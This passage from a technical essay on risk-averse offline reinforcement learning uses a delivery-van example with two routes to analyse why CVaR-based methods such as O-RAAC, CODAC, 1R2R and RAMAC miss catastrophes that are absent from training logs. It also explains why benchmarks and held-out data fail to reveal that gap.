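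*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) describes the general problem. The critic keeps only m quantiles of the distribution, and the error from discarding the rest accumulates with each update. Rowland and colleagues bound the total error, measured as the average gap between the true and estimated quantile functions, by the range of possible returns divided by 2m(1 − γ). With a range of 1,010 points, 200 quantiles and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 250 points. Leaving out the crash on the fast route produces an average gap of only 0.505 points, so a critic could omit it and stay far within the bound. CVaR at level 0.01 divides that gap by 0.01, giving the full error of 50.5 points.

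The distortion can be large when there are few quantiles. In one example from Rowland and colleagues, with two quantiles per state, the critic placed half of the probability on a return of 20, the highest conceivable return, which had a true probability of zero. The upper quantile was using itself as its target, as if the best reward would repeat forever. With 100 quantiles the fit was very close, although one estimate stayed at 20. Reversing the signs of the rewards would make the same error pessimistic, so bootstrapping with few quantiles does not always make the tail too mild.

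### Why stronger risk aversion does not help

A second formula for CVaR, known as its dual form, explains why lowering α does not correct the estimate. Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and return zᵢ. Then

CVaR_α = the minimum over weights ξ of Σ pᵢ ξᵢ zᵢ

where each weight ξᵢ lies between 0 and 1/α, and the reweighted probabilities pᵢξᵢ add up to 1. In other words, an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, at the expense of the others, and CVaR is the mean return after the adversary has done its worst.

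At α = 0.01, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 100. On the true fast route, it raises the chance of a crash from 0.0005 to 0.05, and the mean becomes 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 10 = −40.5, the same value as before. On the crash-free log, the estimated chance of a crash is 0, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at 0. It stays at 0 even if α is lowered to 0.0001, which allows a factor of 10,000. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the essential infimum as the limit of CVaR as α approaches 0. For a list of outcomes, this is the worst one with a positive probability, which is 10 on the crash-free log.

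The dual form also explains why switching to another risk measure does not help. Coherent risk measures are a broad class that satisfies standard consistency conditions and includes CVaR. Each has a dual form with its own set of permitted weights. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses this dual form in an algorithm where a learned model of the environment generates possible next states and the algorithm shifts probability towards the worst of them. The reweighting can make a crash more likely only if the crash is among the states the model generates.

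CVaR protects against only certain kinds of error in the model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) showed that maximising CVaR is equivalent to maximising the mean return when an adversary can perturb the model's probabilities at every step, subject to a budget for the whole episode. If the critic estimates the crash rate at one in 200,000, a hundredth of the true rate, the estimated CVaR at level α = 0.01 is 9.495, exactly the true mean. So the learner can underestimate the crash rate by a factor of up to 100 and its estimated CVaR will not exceed the true mean return. But no choice of α compensates for an estimate of zero, which is too low by an infinite factor. Armengol Urpí and colleagues likewise claim robustness only against particular shifts in the distribution.

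Increasing the penalty for a crash does not help either. If a crash cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the true CVaR of the fast route would fall from −40.5 to about −50,000. The estimate from the crash-free log would still be 10, because the log contains no crash to penalize.

Even with a crash in the log, a larger penalty can take a long time to have its full effect. Rowland and colleagues point out that quantile updates depend on whether a target is above or below the estimate, but not on how far. Suppose one trip in 500 crashed, the step size is 0.1 and the critic is learning the quantile at level 0.001 from whole trips. The estimate falls by an average of 0.1 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 0.0001 per update. It takes about 10 million updates to fall from 10 to −1,000, and about 10 billion to reach −1,000,000. With neural networks and adaptive step sizes, the estimate may fall faster.

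The learner can choose correctly even if its estimate of the crash rate is inaccurate. At α = 0.01 and the original penalty, any estimate above about one in 50,000 brings the fast route's CVaR below 8, so the learner chooses the slow route for the van. With the larger penalty, an estimate of one in 50 million is enough.

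## Does the caution built into offline learning make up for the missing tail?

On the crash-free log, the learner estimates 10 for the fast route and 8 for the slow one. It would correctly choose the slow route if anything lowered the fast route's estimate by more than 2 points relative to the slow route's, even for a reason unrelated to crashes. The caution built into offline methods could do this. A critic often overestimates out-of-distribution actions, and a policy that maximises its estimates will favour the overestimated actions, so these methods lower the estimates for out-of-distribution actions or keep the policy away from them.

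Moghimi and Ku found in 2025 that only a few works had combined this caution with risk aversion. Of these, later methods are most often built on or compared with O-RAAC (2021), CODAC (2021) and 1R2R (2022), which are each cautious in a different way. The claims below about the two routes are inferred from the methods' published equations and are not results reported in the papers.

### O-RAAC: small changes to the operators' actions

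O-RAAC is the offline method of Armengol Urpí and colleagues. It trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. In each state s, this model draws an action b, and the actor then adjusts it:

a = b + λ · ξ(s, b)

The network ξ learns to raise the critic's CVaR, and λ limits the size of the adjustment. The imitation model supplies only a starting point, so all the risk aversion comes from the critic's quantiles.

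Suppose the action is a steering angle at the junction where the two routes split. The imitation model proposes each route on half the trips, and a small adjustment cannot turn one into the other. O-RAAC would therefore keep taking the fast route on about half its trips, as the operators did. That is better than taking it every time, but the limit on adjustments is unrelated to crashes and would equally restrict a critic whose estimates included the crash. With a large λ, the critic determines the route, and this critic rates the fast route higher.

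Even a small adjustment could be harmful at the blind bend, which the operators enter at 30 mph. If λ allows another 3 mph and the critic extrapolates that faster passes earn more, the actor will enter at 33 mph, and the log has no passes at that speed.

### CODAC: lower quantiles for unfamiliar actions

Ma and colleagues leave the policy free and make the critic pessimistic instead. Their method, CODAC, adds a penalty to the critic's training loss. Lemma 3.4 of their paper gives the effect of one round of training on the quantiles:

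new F⁻¹(u) = ordinary F⁻¹(u) − c(s, a), for every level u

The constant c depends on the state and action but not on the level u, so the penalty lowers every quantile of an action, and its CVaR at any α, by the same amount. The distribution keeps its shape and gains no separate crash outcome. To lower the fast route's lowest quantile to its true value of −1,000, c would have to be 1,010, and the critic would then predict −1,000 for an ordinary trip too.

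A constant could still change the ranking if it were larger for the fast route. CODAC sets it in proportion to

c₀ = (μ − β) / β

where β is the share of logged visits in which the operators took the action, and μ is the share that a policy favouring high estimates would give it. In the simplest version of the theory, c is w·c₀/2, where w is the weight of the penalty. An action that looks attractive but seldom appears in the log gets a large penalty. For a familiar action, c₀ can be zero or negative, and a negative value raises the estimate.

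In the two-route log, β is one half for both routes. The fast route has the higher estimate, so its μ exceeds one half, and the penalty lowers its estimate while raising the slow route's. These changes are in the right direction, but the penalty's effect weakens as the estimates approach each other and disappears when they are equal. With w = 10, the estimates settle at about 9.17 for the fast route and 8.83 for the slow one. No value of w puts the slow route ahead. CODAC's practical version fits the quantiles with a different loss, so the shift need not be uniform, but the penalty still weakens in the same way.

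The result depends on how often the operators took the fast route. If they had taken it on only one trip in ten, any w above 0.9 would reverse the ranking and CODAC would choose correctly. If they had taken it on nine trips in ten, the penalty would slightly favour the fast route. CODAC treats the operators' habits as evidence about safety. This is reasonable when they avoid a route because they know it is dangerous, but misleading when they use a route often and have just been lucky.

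Ma and colleagues also prove that CODAC's quantiles are, with high probability, lower bounds on the true ones. That seems to contradict everything above, since an estimate near 10 is no lower bound on −1,000. The explanation lies in the theorem's conditions. It requires c₀ to be positive everywhere, which Ma and colleagues can arrange by adding a constant to all the penalties, although this does nothing to separate two equally familiar routes. It also assumes that the return has a probability density of at least ζ over its whole range, and it requires c to be at least

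Δ = (1/ζ) · √( (5|S| / n) · log(4|S||A| / δ) )

for every state and action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of logged visits and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The factor 1/ζ converts errors in probability into errors in return. Where outcomes are dense, misjudging a probability by 0.001 barely moves a quantile. Where they are sparse, the same mistake can move it across the entire gap between ordinary trips and crashes.

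On the fast route, no trip returns anything between −1,000 and 10, so ζ is zero and the theorem does not apply. If one trip in 10,000 instead had an intermediate return, spread evenly over the gap, ζ would be about 0.0000001. For one decision between two routes, with 500 trips on each and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.225 and Δ would then be about 2.3 million points. Subtracting 2.3 million from every estimate would produce a lower bound, but a critic could produce one without using the log by always predicting −1,000. Even if returns were spread evenly over the whole range, the most favourable case, Δ would be about 230 points.

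### 1R2R: aversion to disagreement between models

Rigter and colleagues wanted a single mechanism to handle both kinds of uncertainty, the randomness of the road and the learner's ignorance of it. Their method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and reward. It then uses the ensemble to simulate short trips. At each step, it draws several candidate next states from the ensemble and gives more weight to the worst ones. The policy trains on these pessimistic trips together with the real ones.

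The networks have no data on actions outside the log, so their predictions for such an action disagree. Some predict bad outcomes, the reweighting gives more weight to those predictions, and the policy learns to avoid the action.

The same reweighting could account for an unseen crash, but only if at least one network predicted it. If one network in ten gave the fast route a crash rate of one in 200 and the rest gave it zero, the ensemble's rate would be one in 2,000, which happens to be correct, and the CVaR at level 0.01 would be −40.5. But all the networks train on the same 500 safe trips, and nothing in that log would lead any of them to predict such a crash rate, so they may well agree that the fast route is safe.

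Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, which gives every outcome some probability. But if ordinary returns on the fast route had a standard deviation of 1, a crash would lie 1,010 standard deviations below the mean, and no practical number of draws would include one. A Gaussian would also fit poorly if the log did contain a crash. Fitted to 499 returns of 10 and one of −1,000, it has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 45. Its CVaR at level 0.01 is about −112, while that of the actual returns is −192. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian models do not suit outcome distributions with several peaks.

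### Safety by imitation

None of these designs recovers the crash, but perhaps a policy does not need information about it. An exact copy of the operators, with the same information and skill, would have the same distribution of trips. It would slow down at the blind bend without a model of what might be behind it, and it would crash at the same rate as they do, even from hazards the log never recorded.

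In the two-route example, this copy takes the fast route on half its trips and crashes once in 4,000. Its CVaR at level 0.01 is −17.2. The risk-averse learner takes the fast route every time and has a CVaR of −40.5, so it does worse than the copy on the criterion it maximises.

Li, Misra and colleagues develop this argument most fully in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and extend it to policies that do not exactly copy the logged behaviour. They trained offline methods on standard robot datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. In many cases the learned policies still outperformed the policies that produced the data. A simulated hopping robot stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged it to.

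Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct" that pessimism gives a policy. A pessimistic method assigns low values to whatever the data does not cover, so it penalises leaving the covered region whatever the rewards are. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the problem of maximising the logged reward without ever leaving the support of the data, which is the set of state-action pairs that the data distribution can produce.

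In a small grid world, recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava. A plain imitator, which copies one action at a time, repeated the moves that led to the lava and failed. The pessimistic learner looked ahead, treated the shortened recordings as bad, and reached the goal with any of the false rewards.

Good performance with false rewards also requires what Li and colleagues call a positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data tend to be good. Data from an optimal policy has this bias, and so does data in which bad runs end early, as when a robot falls and the recording stops. Datasets from a wide mixture of policies have less of it, and the methods needed better rewards on those datasets.

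For safety, it is enough that the data covers only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within the data's support. The learned policy then visits only safe states with high probability. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues tested this on a benchmark for safe learning by deleting every transition that carried a cost and training two standard offline methods on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, which had used the full data, and costs were generally low except in one family of tasks. They describe these results as preliminary and mention medicine as one use, since patients should not have to be harmed to produce training data.

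This is the best evidence that a learner can manage without seeing catastrophes. It applies directly to hazards tied to particular states or actions. If driving into a ditch is always penalized, deleting those transitions leaves a gap in the data, and a pessimistic policy avoids the gap. But deleting one crash from 2,000 trips on the fast route leaves 1,999 safe trips, so there is no gap for the policy to avoid.

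The safety condition also applies to the distribution behind the data, not to the finite log. Operators who drive the fast route will eventually crash on it, so crashes are in the support of their behaviour even if their first 500 trips went well. The condition that the data covers only safe states is then false, even though every state in the log is safe. Deleting crashes afterwards makes the condition appear to hold, but the remaining transitions no longer show how often the route leads out of the safe region.

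Finally, a guarantee that holds "with high probability" allows a small failure rate, which shrinks with more data and more pessimism. In the van example, the learner chooses correctly at α = 0.01 only if it can distinguish a crash rate of about one in 50,000 from zero, so even a small allowed failure rate could be enough for it to miss the crash.

The proofs cover only specific algorithms, which do not include O-RAAC, CODAC or 1R2R. CODAC extends CQL, an earlier method that failed almost completely with false rewards on every dataset for one of the walking robots. Being conservative is therefore not enough to give a risk-averse method the survival instinct.

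### RAMAC's bound on unfamiliar actions

*RAMAC* applies the imitation argument to risk-averse learning. Its actor is a generative model that turns random noise into an action, and it trains on a sum of two losses:

total loss = imitation loss + η · risk loss

The imitation loss is low when the actor reproduces the logged actions, and the risk loss is the negative of the critic's CVaR. The actor can represent several distinct behaviors, such as taking one of two routes, and shift probability between them. O-RAAC's adjustments cannot do this, and *RAMAC* also proves that they can push an action outside the data when the original action is near the edge of the data. In its tests on simulated robots, 2.7% to 10.8% of O-RAAC's actions were far from any in the data, compared with 0.8% to 2.0% of RAMAC's.

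The analysis has two steps. Let d be the probability that the policy takes an out-of-distribution action in a given state. The first step bounds it by

d ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the learned policy reproduces the operators' choices. It is zero for an exact copy. The second step bounds the harm to the lower tail:

CVaR of the policy ≥ CVaR of its familiar actions − (d/α) · (highest return − lowest return)

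The last term is the loss from unfamiliar actions, which imitation keeps small. The term before it is the tail of the familiar actions, however bad that tail is. A policy that always takes the fast route has d = 0, and the bound correctly puts its CVaR at −40.5 or higher, but this gives no reason to choose the slow route.

The bound is also loose at realistic error rates. With α = 0.01 and a range of 1,010 points, it allows a loss of about 760 points when the share of unfamiliar actions, d, is 0.0075. Guaranteeing a loss below 2 points would require fewer than one unfamiliar action in 50,000. *RAMAC* presents the theory as guidance and claims no guarantee for finite data.

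A toy problem in the paper shows how much the method depends on having bad outcomes in the data. Safe actions form a central cluster, and actions in a ring around it have a higher mean return but rare large penalties. Early in training, the policy put much of its probability on the ring. The probability moved to the centre only after the critic had learned the ring's low returns, mostly between 400 and 800 passes of training. Without those penalties in the log, nothing in the data would have led the critic to rate the centre above the ring.

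For some tasks, the training also clips the critic's targets to a range such as −300 to 300, to limit the effect of rare outliers. A crash of −1,000 would then count as −300. The fast route's CVaR would rise from −40.5 to −5.5, which is still low enough to lead to the right choice.

### Improving on the operators

Every attempt to improve on the operators gives up some of the safety inherited from them. For the two routes, this trade-off is easy to calculate from RAMAC's loss. With η = 1, the policy that minimises the loss takes the fast route on 81% of trips if the CVaRs are estimated from the crash-free log, but on 1% if the true CVaRs are used.

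| Policy | Trips on the fast route | Trips per crash | True CVaR at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route only | 0% | no crashes | 8 |
| Exact copy of the operators | 50% | 4,000 | −17.2 |
| RAMAC's loss, η = 1, crash-free log | 81% | 2,470 | −32.8 |
| Risk-averse learner without restraint | 100% | 2,000 | −40.5 |

Raising η moves the policy toward the last row, and lowering it moves the policy toward the copy. No setting of η produces the slow route, because each term in the loss either scores that route incorrectly or does not distinguish it from the alternatives.

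The damage is limited when there is only one decision. If the learned policy takes no action more than K times as often as the operators did, its crash rate is at most K times theirs. For the two routes, K is at most 2. This bound holds without any knowledge of the hazard, so the policy inherits some of the operators' safety. But the factors multiply over a trip. If a policy takes certain actions 1.1 times as often as the operators did, over 50 decisions in a row, it can make a particular sequence of actions about 117 times as common (1.1⁵⁰). The operators may have taken each action often but almost never combined them.

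### Small errors over a long trip

A policy that aims only to copy will still make mistakes. Suppose it makes one decision per second on a ten-minute trip, and one decision in 10,000 differs from what the operators would do. About 6% of trips will then include such a mistake. If one mistake in 100 ends in a crash, this adds about one crash every 1,700 trips, which is a higher rate than the fast route's own.

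One departure can also lead to another. As Armengol Urpí and colleagues note, a policy learned from a log visits a different mix of states from the one in the log. A van that drifts slightly wide in a bend is in a position the operators seldom occupied, so the log has fewer examples of how to recover from it, or none if the operators were skilled enough never to drift wide.

The survival instinct is meant to help here, since a pessimistic policy chooses actions expected to keep it in situations the data covers. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the difficulty of finding such a policy in practice.

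### What the operators knew

A policy that imitates the operators can also be much more dangerous than they were if they acted on information that the log omits. Suppose the log omits the temperature, and the fast route from the earlier example is dangerous only on ice. One trip in ten takes place on ice, when a trip on the fast route ends in a crash one time in 50. The operators take the fast route on half their trips overall but never on icy days, so they never crash.

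A policy that matches the log perfectly takes the fast route on half its trips, whatever the weather. It crashes on 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 of them, or one in 1,000, even though the drivers it learned from had no crashes. More data or more pessimism would not help, because the fast route appears in the log as often as the slow one. The guarantees from Li and colleagues and from *RAMAC* do not cover this case, because both model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the state contains everything that affects what happens next.

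Physical skill can be missing in the same way. A van can follow the operators' policy but react more slowly than they do, and so brake too late at the blind bend.

### Deployment beyond the log

Even a policy that copied the logged operators perfectly would have more crashes than you would expect from the log if a company used it widely. If the operators crash once in 4,000 trips on average, a log of 1,000 trips will probably contain no crashes, but a fleet that copies them for a million trips will have about 250.

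The larger fleet will also meet events that the log never contained. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road just beyond the bend once in 100,000 trips. A log of 1,000 trips has a 1% chance of including such an event, while a million trips will include about ten. Experienced drivers would usually cope, but without a fallen tree in the log, the learned policy has no example of how they would do it. Pessimism cannot keep the van within the data either. It discourages unfamiliar actions, but the tree makes the situation unfamiliar however the van drives into the bend.

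## Would existing benchmarks or held-out logs reveal the problem?

Before deploying a learned driving policy, a company will probably look at the method's scores on published benchmarks and test the policy on held-out trips, but neither check is likely to reveal the problem if crashes are missing from the training data. In the main experiments on risk-averse offline learning, the hazard that lowered returns in testing had also lowered returns in the training data, and trips held out from a crash-free log contain no crashes either.

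### Was the hazard in the training data?

The table lists the hazards in the experiments behind O-RAAC, CODAC, 1R2R and RAMAC. The expected counts follow from the published probabilities.

| Test | Hazard | Source of the log | Hazard events to expect in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC, running robot | 10% chance per step of losing 70 points above a speed limit | Logged runs, with penalties added afterwards | 20 in a 200-step run above the limit |
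| CODAC, point robot | 10% chance per step of losing 50 points inside a circle | 100 training episodes of a risk-neutral agent | About 9, if it trained as it later performed |
| 1R2R, walking robots | Wind that can knock the robot over | Agents in the same windy simulation | Falls, in unknown numbers |
| RAMAC, toy problem | 5% chance of losing 40 points on a ring of actions | 10,000 samples, 80% of them on the ring | 400 |
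| RAMAC, running robot | 5% chance per step of losing 70 points above a speed limit | Logged runs, with penalties added afterwards | 10 in a 200-step run above the limit |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues motivate their method with the case of data from safe policies, but most of the data in their robot tests lay in the risky region. A run spent entirely above the speed limit would lose about 1,400 points to penalties and would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of avoiding them all. The penalties were introduced after the logs were produced, so the agents that produced them had no reason to avoid the penalties, as competent operators would have.

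O-RAAC did well with this much evidence of danger in the data. It raised the running robot's CVaR at level 0.1 from 9 to 214 on the medium-quality data and from 100 to 595 on the expert data. A policy that only imitated the medium-quality data scored 10, because it also copied the behaviour's exposure to the penalties.

The expert result is weaker evidence for risk aversion than it looks, because the penalties were frequent enough that avoiding them raised the average return. The penalty averages 7 points for each step above the limit, and O-RAAC's mean return rose as well, from 727 to 1,180. A risk-neutral version of the method also learned to slow down on this dataset and reached a CVaR of 556.

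Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on a point robot that had to reach a corner of a square with a risky circle in the middle. They trained a risk-neutral agent there and used all the data it recorded during training as the log. They then ran each learned policy for 100 episodes and counted the steps it spent inside the circle.

| Policy | CVaR at level 0.1 | Steps in the risky circle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral agent that produced the log | −49.9 | 94 |
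| O-RAAC | −64.1 | 139 |
| CODAC, maximising the mean | −52.0 | 108 |
| CODAC, maximising CVaR | −14.7 | 0 |

CODAC's risk-averse version avoided the circle completely, although Ma and colleagues say that the log contained no such behaviour. The result is impressive, but catastrophe-free logs pose the reverse problem. CODAC had to learn a safe path from a log that contained the danger, whereas a log from competent operators contains the safe path but not the danger.

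In the same comparison with a four-legged robot, CODAC was again the safest, but it still entered the risky region. It spent 348 steps there, compared with 1,196 for O-RAAC and 2,247 for the agent that had produced the log.

Rigter and colleagues used hazards that arise from the simulation itself. In one task, a trader must convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. The log came from a trader who acted at random, but it still records what happens when the rate falls, because the rate does not depend on the trader. Another task simulates 1,000 days of HIV treatment with drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. In the third, changing winds push walking robots, which may fall and end the episode early.

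The wind task is the closest of these to driving, because the agents that produced the log had to cope with the hazard themselves. But Rigter and colleagues tested in the same wind, and no step in their procedure removed the falls from the log. 1R2R also seems to rely heavily on logged outcomes. When they trained the policy only on data simulated by its learned models, its CVaR on one of the walking tasks fell from 46.0 to 1.8, on a scale where 100 is an expert's mean score.

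*RAMAC* is the most explicit about its training data. It adds the penalties to the logged rewards and states that the policy is therefore trained on the hazard "rather than only being tested under hazards". The learner is given the penalties but no marker for where the hazard lies. In the toy problem, ordinary rewards average 9 on the ring and 5 in the safe centre. With 400 penalties in the log, a critic can estimate a CVaR at level 0.1 of about −11 for the ring and 4.5 for the centre.

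On the robot tasks, RAMAC had a higher CVaR than O-RAAC in five of six comparisons. For the running robot, RAMAC scored 805 and O-RAAC 743 on one dataset, and 279 and −34 on another. The exception was a hopping robot, where RAMAC scored −167 and O-RAAC 375. These scores measure how well each method uses penalties that appear in its training data.

### What a good benchmark score can hide

A high CVaR score does not always come from learning the lower tail. Ma and colleagues found that the risk-neutral version of CODAC, which maximises the mean, often did as well on CVaR as the version that maximises CVaR. On medium-quality data from the hopping robot, the two scored 953 and 976. On similar data from a walking robot, the risk-neutral version scored higher, at 1,159 against 902. They suggest that mean and CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets. Staying upright for longer improves both.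 Rigter and colleagues similarly found that a risk-neutral method was among the best on CVaR in the HIV task.

The tests also use information from outside the log. Ma and colleagues chose CODAC's settings by trying policies in the environment, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Rigter and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for each version of 1R2R and kept the one that performed best online for each dataset. Even if a log had contained no falls, this selection would have favoured settings that happened to prevent them. A company that uses offline learning because it cannot accept crashes cannot choose its settings this way.

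But trying out policies would not help much either if crashes are very rare. Suppose a company tests two candidate policies on 200 trips each, one that takes the fast route and one that takes the slow route. The fast policy has a 90% chance of finishing all 200 trips without a crash, in which case it scores 10 on every trip and wins the comparison.

By the same arithmetic, the published evaluations are large enough to reliably detect frequent penalties, but not an event as rare as the fast route's crash.

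| Number of test episodes | Used for | Chance of seeing a crash that happens once in 2,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Each CVaR score in *RAMAC* | 2.5% |
| 100 | Each CODAC policy in the navigation tests | 4.9% |
| 200 | Each evaluation of a policy in 1R2R's HIV task | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | All of 1R2R's final HIV evaluations for a method | 99.3% |

With 50 episodes, CVaR at level 0.1 is the average of the worst five. If a method had learned to take a route with a crash rate of one in 2,000, its score would almost always look excellent. Even 10,000 trips would only roughly estimate the fast route's CVaR at level 0.01. They would contain about five crashes, so the standard error would be about 23 points.

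Ma and colleagues also compared the CVaR that the critic predicted with the CVaR that the policy achieved, using 100 runs from each of ten starting states. On one dataset from the walking robot, CODAC predicted 60 and achieved 86. On another, it predicted −128 and achieved 265. Both predictions were cautious, as CODAC's designers intended. The same comparison could show that a critic trained on a log without the hazard had underestimated the risk, provided that the hazard occurred often enough in the test runs. This experiment didn't test that case, because its critic had trained on data that included the hazard.

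### Held-out trips from the same operators

The standard check in most of machine learning is to set aside part of the data, train on the rest and measure how well the model predicts the part set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training data, but not a gap that both parts share.

Suppose an engineer trains a critic on 400 of the 500 fast trips and holds out the other 100. If no trip crashed, the critic predicts 10 and every held-out trip returns 10. The prediction error is zero and no held-out trip falls below the predicted 1% quantile, so the critic does not appear too optimistic.

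Held-out data can even favour the wrong model. Suppose the engineer must choose between this critic and one that has somehow learned the fast route's true distribution, with a crash once in 2,000 trips. A sample of 100 held-out trips has a 95% chance of containing no crash. In that case, the true distribution has a slightly higher loss than the flat estimate of 10, so an engineer who picks the critic with the lower loss discards the correct one.

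If the log does contain one crash, the result depends on where the split puts it. With 80% probability it is among the 400 training trips. The critic then estimates a CVaR at level 0.01 of −242.5, while the held-out trips give 10, so the estimate looks far too pessimistic. With 20% probability it is among the held-out trips, and the critic estimates 10 while the held-out trips give −1,000. Repeating the split many times would reveal how unstable the estimate is, but on a log without a crash every split gives 10, so the estimate looks stable.

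More held-out trips help only if the log lacks a crash by chance. In that case, another 1,000 trips on the fast route would have a 39% chance of including at least one crash. More trips don't help if crashes are missing because of the drivers' skills and habits, since the held-out drivers have the same skills and habits. They also don't help if a curator deleted the crashes before anyone split the log, since neither part would then contain any.

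A log from other drivers could reveal more, especially if they were less experienced, like the SHRP 2 teenagers, or drove in different conditions. But it would still show how those drivers fare in a situation, and the learned policy may fare differently.

Engineers can try to account for the difference between the operators' policy and the learned one through off-policy evaluation, which reweights the logged trips. Each trip counts in proportion to

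w = π(a) / β(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the learned policy takes the logged action and β(a) is the probability that the operators took it. If the learned policy always takes the fast route and the operators took it half the time, each fast trip has a weight of 2 and each slow trip a weight of 0. The weighted log then consists only of fast trips, as it should. But their returns are all 10, and so is every estimate of the lower tail.

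Testing the parts of a learning method separately may not reveal the gap either. Moghimi and Ku train a policy to maximise the average of a function h of the return, and they update h using the estimated return distribution. For CVaR at level 0.01 on a route whose 1% quantile is 10, their formula gives

h(z) = 10 + 100 · min(z − 10, 0)

The log without crashes gives the correct 1% quantile, and therefore the correct h, which would assign a crash a value of −100,990. The average of h over the fast route's true distribution is 0.9995 × 10 + 0.0005 × (−100,990) = −40.5, which is the correct CVaR, but its average over the log is 10. An engineer who compared the learned h with the true one would find no error, because the error is entirely in the returns the learner applies it to.

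### Guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution

Some statistical guarantees hold whatever the shape of the distribution, so they apply to the fast route despite its rare crashes. But they are weaker than a risk-averse learner needs.

Conformal prediction is a common source of such guarantees. In its simplest form, it assumes that trips are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The last of 501 trips then has at most a 1 in 501 chance of being worse than all the others. So after 500 logged trips that all returned 10, the chance that the next one returns less than 10 is at most 0.2%. The true chance is 0.05%, so the guarantee is correct. But it limits only how often a trip falls below 10, not how far below, so the next bad trip might return 9 or −1,000.

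(The 0.2% is an average over all the logs that the operators might have produced. It does not promise that the rate is below 0.2% for every log that happens to be clean.)

To obtain a guarantee about one particular log, we can ask which crash rates are compatible with it. Setting the chance of a crash-free log of n trips, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives an upper limit on the crash rate p, with 95% confidence, of

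p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 500 trips, the upper limit on the crash rate is 0.6%, or one crash in 167 trips. To turn this into a lower limit on CVaR, we need the worst possible return, which we can't learn from a crash-free log. If that return is −1,000, the fast route's CVaR at level 0.01 is at least −593. The true value of −40.5 is well above this limit, so the guarantee holds.

The same calculation gives −594 for the slow route. Because the guarantee allows for an unseen disaster on both routes, the fast route stays slightly ahead. To show that the fast route is acceptable, the learner would need to establish that it crashes less than about once in 50,000 trips, which takes about 151,000 trips without a crash. With only 500 logged trips on each route, a learner that required this evidence before taking either one would have to reject both.

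These guarantees also cover only trips that arise in the same way as those in the log, with the same operators, roads and reaction times. If the learned policy brakes half a second later, its trips are no longer exchangeable with the logged ones and the limit does not apply. The guarantees are averages over situations, so a 0.6% limit on the crash rate for all fast trips could hold even if the rate were much higher on the few that take place on ice.

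Certifying a data filter does not avoid these limits. Suppose a curator uses an automatic filter to keep only safe episodes, and inspectors find no crash in a random sample of 3,000 kept episodes. They can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the kept episodes contain a crash. This is useful to someone who wants to train an imitator on clean examples, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the filter removed. A filter that removes every crash would do best on this test, but would leave no crashes in the log for estimating the lower tail.

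### Deleting the hazard on purpose

A direct test would remove the catastrophes from the training data, train the method, and evaluate the policy with the hazard present. In the nearest published test, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions that carried a cost, but this left gaps in the data that a pessimistic policy could avoid. A test for missing outcomes has to keep the risky action in the log and remove only its bad results.

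How the experimenter deletes the hazard therefore matters a great deal. There are three obvious ways to do it in the test with the running robot.

- Deleting every step above the speed limit removes fast running altogether. It becomes an out-of-distribution action, and pessimism may be enough to avoid it.
- Deleting every episode with a penalty has almost the same effect, because hardly any episode with much fast running escapes a penalty.
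- Leaving the penalties out of the training rewards keeps all the fast running in the log and makes it look safe. This creates the missing outcome.

The last version would be easy to run on the existing benchmark. The original datasets have no random penalties, so an experimenter could train on them and add the penalties only in testing. *RAMAC* explicitly distinguishes its own setup from this one. The training data would give a learner no visible reason to slow down, and a learner that only imitated the medium-quality data would have a CVaR of about 10. If a method scored near O-RAAC's 214 instead, its caution must have come from something other than logged penalties.

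It would still be an extreme test, because an unfiltered log with so many fast steps would almost certainly contain penalties if the chance of one were 10% per step. A more realistic version would make the penalty much rarer and much larger. A chance of about 2.5 in a million per step would produce an average of one penalty in 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The experimenter could then generate many logs without filtering them and report the results separately for those that happen to contain no penalty.

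The random penalties also come without warning. A robot running just above the limit may or may not lose 70 points, and nothing it does beforehand affects the draw, so there are no recoveries to learn from. The windy walking task would be better for testing near-misses, because a robot can stumble and regain its balance. One log could omit only the falls, and another both the falls and the bad stumbles. A remedy that relies on near-misses should work on the first log and fail on the second.

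Deleting episodes also makes the log smaller, which could itself lower performance, so the test needs a control in which the experimenter deletes the same number of ordinary episodes. The experimenter must use the same settings for every log and choose them without trying policies in the dangerous environment.

We can calculate what such a test should find for the two routes. Suppose the full log has 20,000 trips on each route, with ten crashes on the fast one. Even a single crash in the log would lower the fast route's estimated CVaR at level 0.01 to 4.95, below the slow route's 8. The last column gives the share of the loss from deletion that each policy avoids.

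| Policy | Choice | True CVaR at level 0.01 | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse learner, full log | Slow route | 8 | 100% |
| Risk-averse learner, ten ordinary fast trips deleted | Slow route | 8 | 100% |
| Risk-averse learner, all ten crashes deleted | Fast route | −40.5 | 0% |
| Exact copy of the operators | Each route half the time | −17.2 | 48% |

The comparison should include plain imitation because it avoids almost half of the loss without estimating any risk. Otherwise, a new method that avoided 40% of the loss could look like a partial success, even though imitation does better.

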